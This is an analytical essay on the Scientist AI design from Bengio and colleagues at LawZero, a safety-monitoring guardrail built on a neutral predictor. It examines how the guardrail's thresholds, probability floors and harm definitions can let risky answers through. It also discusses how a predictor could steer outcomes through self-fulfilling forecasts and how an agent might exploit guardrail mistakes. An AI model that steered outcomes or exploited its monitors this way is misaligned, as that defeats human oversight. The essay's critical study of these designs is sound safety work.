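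LawZero points out that the predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a particular moral principle without caring about the principle. This resembles Nagel's reply about mixed claims. If a human rights lawyer defines torture to include a week without sleep, the system can estimate how likely it is that an interrogation programme involves torture. The lawyer has supplied the value judgement, and another lawyer can supply a different one. This works well for users who provide a definition, but if a user asks only whether the programme is "abusive", the system has to interpret the word.

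### A prior that is meant to be neutral

The predictor is trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a prior on all the data. Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior and suggest one that favours theories with short descriptions. If each extra binary digit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, a theory that takes ten more digits to state than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of its rival's weight. The two become equally probable only if the evidence is about a thousand times more probable under the longer theory than under the shorter one.

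The length of a description depends on the language. Theories about deceptive AI are shorter in a language with a single term for "coordinated deception" than in one that has to spell the idea out. The choice of language hardly matters for questions with plenty of data, but it could matter a great deal for human extinction. As with Carnap's λ, ethical reasons could influence the choice but do not have to. Bengio and colleagues assume that they do not, and exclude priors engineered to cause harm from their analysis.

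The design does more to support the claim that the predictor is disinterested. Developers may train the predictor only on how well it fits a fixed set of data. They may not reward it or choose between versions of it based on what happens after people read its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. Under their definition, relabelling future events in a way that leaves the past and every prior probability unchanged should not affect the predictor's training.

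The paper's example is a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. Readers react to the published forecast in a way that makes any forecast from 25% to 75% correct, so a forecast of 60% for "up" makes "up" 60% likely. A predictor could therefore steer the number while its forecasts stayed accurate. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat the two directions alike. It must give "down" at −10 the same chance it gives "up" at +10, and at zero it must give each direction 50%. So it cannot push the number towards +10 from both sides.

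The AI could still push the number towards zero by giving "up" a 60% probability when the number is at −10 and "down" a 60% probability when it is at +10. Bengio and colleagues concede this and acknowledge that the neutrality holds "only up to the evenness of the prior". If the prior favoured upward moves, swapping up and down would change the prior probabilities, and the rule would no longer forbid steering upwards. Even a perfectly even prior would not settle the independence claim.

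### Which hypotheses the system considers

A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might bear on a question. The predictor gives each of them a probability and can average over the results. Suppose an engineer asks how likely a bridge is to fail within ten years, and the predictor's immediate answer is 2%. The Explainer then proposes that the steel has hidden corrosion. If the predictor gives corrosion a 10% chance, failure a 30% chance with corrosion and a 1% chance without it, the answer becomes:

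0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039

A perfectly consistent predictor would have given 3.9% at once, whichever hypotheses the Explainer generated. A real predictor will sometimes be inconsistent, so its answer will depend on which hypotheses the Explainer generates. Training pushes the predictor towards consistency, but a hypothesis can correct the answer only if the Explainer generates it.

Fornasiere and colleagues do not think the Explainer, the component that generates hypotheses, has to be as neutral as the predictor. They write that it may even produce self-serving arguments, provided the predictor evaluates them neutrally. That seems right when the Explainer proposes a bad argument, but not when it leaves out a good one. The Explainer's statements can also affect what users pay attention to, because the system can show them alongside the probability. An engineer who reads "3.9%, mainly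 because of possible corrosion" will probably inspect the steel and may not think about the foundations.

### When the system says nothing

Before the surrounding software releases an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate what the answer would do. The designers describe a harmful event, H. The predictor then estimates the chance of H if the system releases the answer and the chance if it withholds it. The guardrail compares the two on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

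rise = ln(odds of H if the system answers) − ln(odds of H if it stays silent)

If the rise is at least α, a threshold that someone has set, the system returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of a probability.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% probability that they would. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause an event the designers have marked as harmful, so the system returns "noprediction".

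LawZero gives no figure for the risk if the system stays silent. If that risk is 1% and answering raises it to 30%, the odds of harm go from about 0.01 to 0.43. Their natural logarithm rises by 3.7, so any α up to 3.7 would block the answer. If instead the user already has a working recipe and the risk without an answer is 25%, the rise is only 0.25. A system with an α of 1 would then release the answer, although the risk afterwards is still 30%. The guardrail limits how much an answer adds to the risk, so it can allow answers to people who are already dangerous.

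The choice of scale also matters:

| Chance of harm if silent | Chance of harm if the system answers | Rise in log-odds | Extra harmful events per million such answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 5% | 34.5% | 2.3 | 295,000 |
| 1% | 30% | 3.7 | 290,000 |

The first two answers count the same, although the second causes about 33,000 times as many harmful events. With an α of 3, the guardrail would release the second answer and block the third, even though the third does slightly less harm than the second. Jeffrey's physician would instead multiply the change in probability by the loss, and would find the second answer far worse than the first.

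Log-odds are easier to defend when H is a catastrophe. If H is human extinction, a tenfold increase from one in a million may well be intolerable, but a guardrail that measured the increase in percentage points would barely respond to it. For a minor injury, log-odds look much too strict when probabilities are low. Choosing a scale therefore means deciding how much an increase in a rare risk matters compared with an increase in a common one, which is a value judgement even though it looks like a choice of units.

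An even smaller technical detail, the minimum probability, also lets whoever sets it decide which small risks the guardrail can detect. Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so Bengio and colleagues clip the probabilities, treating anything below a small floor as equal to the floor. If a developer set the floor at 0.1%, both probabilities in the first row would become 0.1%, the rise in log-odds would be zero, and the guardrail would not detect the increase. With a floor of one in ten million, the rise would be 2.3.

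### What counts as harm, and when silence is harmful

Bengio and colleagues say that the choice of H is a normative decision and that people should make it. They call it a very difficult question and do not try to settle it. They think a definition that could withstand pressure from a powerful AI might by itself solve the alignment problem. Their examples of H include a system escaping human oversight, severe harm to the mental health of a chatbot's users, and a concentration of resources in one actor "beyond a specified threshold". To set that threshold, someone must decide how much economic or political power is too much.

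In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) thought it impossible to state the difference between right and wrong formally without listing every case, so the design leaves H in ordinary language. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that when a description of harm has several possible meanings, the predictor will hedge between them and the guardrail will probably reject the request.

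Hedging between readings is not always that cautious. Suppose H is "serious psychological harm", and the chance of it is 1% if the system stays silent. Answering leaves the chance at 1% on a narrow reading of H but raises it to 20% on a broad one. A predictor that assigns the two readings equal probability will report 10.5%, a rise of about 2.5 in log-odds. With an α of 3, the system will answer, although it would refuse on the broad reading alone, where the rise is 3.2. Acting on the worst plausible reading would be safer, but then someone has to decide which readings are plausible.

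The guardrail also does not account for the value of an answer. Jeffrey's threshold is set by weighing two kinds of loss against each other, whereas α limits only the harm from answering. A hospital toxicologist might ask about the same toxin to treat a patient. If H covers only deliberate poisonings, a slight increase in that risk counts against answering her, and the guardrail gives no weight to the patient's survival.

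Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their rule assumes silence is the cautious option. Where silence is risky, they write, "the appropriate threshold requires separate analysis". That exception covers much of medicine and most disaster warnings. Widening H to include deaths from missing advice would help, but H either happens or does not, so if H is "somebody dies", one death counts the same as a thousand.

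### Who sets the limits

Limiting the effect of each answer does not limit their total effect. Suppose α is 0.1 and the system gives a hundred answers that each raise the log-odds of H by 0.09. If the effects add up, the total rise is 9, which turns a risk of one in a million into a risk of about 0.8%. Bengio and colleagues therefore define a second limit, A_safe, for the system's entire period of use. They do not prove that the rule for single answers keeps the total below A_safe. They mention an overall risk budget as one option, which would raise a question of fairness. The operator could allocate the budget to whoever asks first, divide it equally, or reserve most of it for hospitals.

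A_safe also determines which predictors count as dangerous in their main theorem. A predictor is dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe. The theorem says:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained predictors with about the same error. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their illustration, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to miss 100 dangerous moments with each of 100 users. If each miss had a 1% chance and the misses were independent, the chance of missing all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

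The paper stresses that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. This matters because a single misunderstanding of how manipulation works could cause all 10,000 misses together. In practice, neither R nor C can be computed directly. Testers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small. A stricter A_safe also makes more predictors count as dangerous, which can weaken the guarantee.

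It is less clear who would choose the numbers. In the paper, the designer fixes A_safe, while α is at one point "user-specified". In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio called the guardrail's threshold "a normative choice" that society makes, depending on the kind of harm. These statements could be consistent if, for example, a law set the limits and designers applied them. But the design includes no procedure for society to decide, and until it does, the developer will choose in practice.

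LawZero would also limit the questions users can ask. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version might be safe if users could ask only about facts, not about what someone would say, and could not ask how agents would behave. Their example is a user who asks how an expert chemist would make LSD. Taken literally, the ban on asking about agents' behavior would also exclude questions about bank runs, elections and loan defaults, which all depend on how people behave.

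### Forecasts that would all come true

In the example of the bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct if published. For each number, the predictor estimates how likely a run would be if the system published that forecast. This leaves the surrounding software to choose which forecast to publish.

Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for this choice, and allow the software to select the forecast with the lowest probability of H. If H includes bank runs, software using that rule would publish 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues instead suggest that the choice could ignore consequences, for example by picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". That would presumably be 60%, the closest to even odds. Ignoring consequences keeps values out of the choice, but it would be hard to explain to depositors, because a hundred such banks would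 have about 60 runs under this rule and about 10 under the other.

Elections make the blind rule more attractive. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if voters trusted a capable AI enough, it could predict a win for either candidate and be right. A system that always chose the forecast with the lowest risk of H might help elect whichever candidate it rated less likely to start a war. The criterion would be explicit and auditable, but most people would still not want a machine to apply it. A better rule for this case, given in the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, is to withhold forecasts that would influence elections.

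When no forecast is self-consistent, the software may publish the one that comes closest. For the intensive-care patients, that is again 70%, the forecast that leaves them without the extra care. If the hospital also gives no extra care when it has no forecast, the guardrail would not block this one, because withholding it would lead to just as many deaths. A safety criterion could prevent this, but someone would have to think to include it.

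### Whether H stays outside the predictor

Bengio and colleagues write that H "impacts only the deployed Guardrail and our analysis of the system". But they also require training to give at least a minimum weight to safety questions, such as whether releasing an answer would change the chance of H. A developer who changed H would therefore also change the mix of training questions.

This makes no difference for a perfectly trained predictor, because the correct posterior has the lowest loss on every question, whatever the weights. The weights do affect an imperfect predictor, for much the same reason that the choice of scoring rule matters. Suppose a pesticide has a 2% chance of harming people and a 10% chance of harming bees, and the predictor is too crude to tell the two questions apart, so it has to give both the same answer. If training uses squared error and weights the questions equally,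 the best shared answer is 6%. If H concerns only people, and the question about people gets four-fifths of the weight, the best shared answer is 3.6%. The answer about bees is then less accurate because the designers cared more about people.

Bengio and colleagues do restrict the weights. If two questions differ only by a relabelling of the future that leaves the prior unchanged, the weights must treat them alike. Such a relabelling seems unlikely to turn a question about people into one about bees, so the restriction would not help the beekeeper.

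Fornasiere and colleagues draw a distinction that partly justifies the weighting. They say that a classifier that gives double weight to one class has a preference. If the true probability of harm is 10% and training counts every harmful case twice, the best answer becomes 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%, even for a perfect predictor. Giving double weight to a question leaves the correct answer unchanged and only makes errors on that question count more in training.

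The weighting does not threaten the disinterest claim, because the predictor still gains nothing whether or not harm happens. But the independence claim, taken strictly, is false for any predictor whose errors depend on H. LawZero plans to train small models, and could estimate the size of this effect by training two of them with different harmful events and comparing their answers to questions that concern neither event.

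The requirement is sensible, because a guardrail that is inaccurate about harm is of little use. But it goes too far to claim that H affects only the guardrail and the analysis.

### The case for putting values where people can see them

Even if all this only moves the values around, as a critic might say, their location matters. Anyone with access could read H, lower α from 3 to 2, and list the answers that the system would then withhold, without retraining the predictor. In a language model trained on human ratings, the raters' values are mixed in with everything else the model has learned, whereas Scientist AI's training would not use anyone's approval of an answer.

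This is an advantage of the design, but only if somebody does the audit and it covers more than H and α. The labels on the databases, the language of the prior, the weights on the training questions and the floor for small probabilities can all affect which answers people get.

LawZero's researchers do not think that everyone should be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues write that human science is "rightly situated", meaning that the interests of human life shape it, and cite Longino among others. They want a disinterested machine because they are not yet sure that AI can handle the responsibility of having interests. Jeffrey wanted neutral reports because scientists do not know each user's stakes, whereas LawZero's researchers worry about what a machine with goals might do. Their decision to build a neutral predictor is therefore an ethical one, and they openly defend it as such.

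The online post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method falls short in practice and in theory, and that even if it succeeded, it would lead to the same kinds of alignment failures as AI agents. The second objection is most plausible when someone uses the predictor to choose actions. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees do not rule out such use, and leave the safety of agents built on the predictor for later work.

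### From a predictor to an agent

In earlier talks, Bengio had presented Scientist AI mainly as a goal-free predictor that could serve as a safe oracle. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the way he had communicated this "could have been better". The predictor is the first stage. LawZero plans to use it as a guardrail for other companies' agents, and then to build its own agent on the same principles. Bengio also said that the guardrail is already "a kind of agentic thing", because it decides whether an answer goes out.

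Wiblin raised the old criticism that anyone can turn an oracle into an agent by asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal. Bengio agreed that his agent would work roughly like that. The predictor would estimate the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. To stop the agent from exploiting the guardrail's mistakes, LawZero would train the agent and the guardrail together and have the system reject questions on which its estimates are unreliable.

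This is a large change to Jeffrey's division of labour. A predictor gives people the probabilities of various results, but an agent also has to rank the results. Suppose one action has a 90% chance of achieving the user's goal and a 2% chance of causing harm, while a second has an 80% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of harm. If success and harm are independent, the first action has about an 88% chance of achieving the goal without causing harm, and the second has about an 80% chance. An agent that only maximised this probability would choose the first.

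In doing so, it would treat harming someone as no worse than failing at the task. If harm is 1,000 times as bad as failure, the expected loss is 20.1 for the first action and 1.2 for the second. A guardrail that blocked any action with more than a 1% chance of harm would also lead to the second action, but somebody has to choose the 1% threshold. A user who saw all four probabilities could make the comparison herself, but a user who saw only the finished task would not know there was a safer way to do it.
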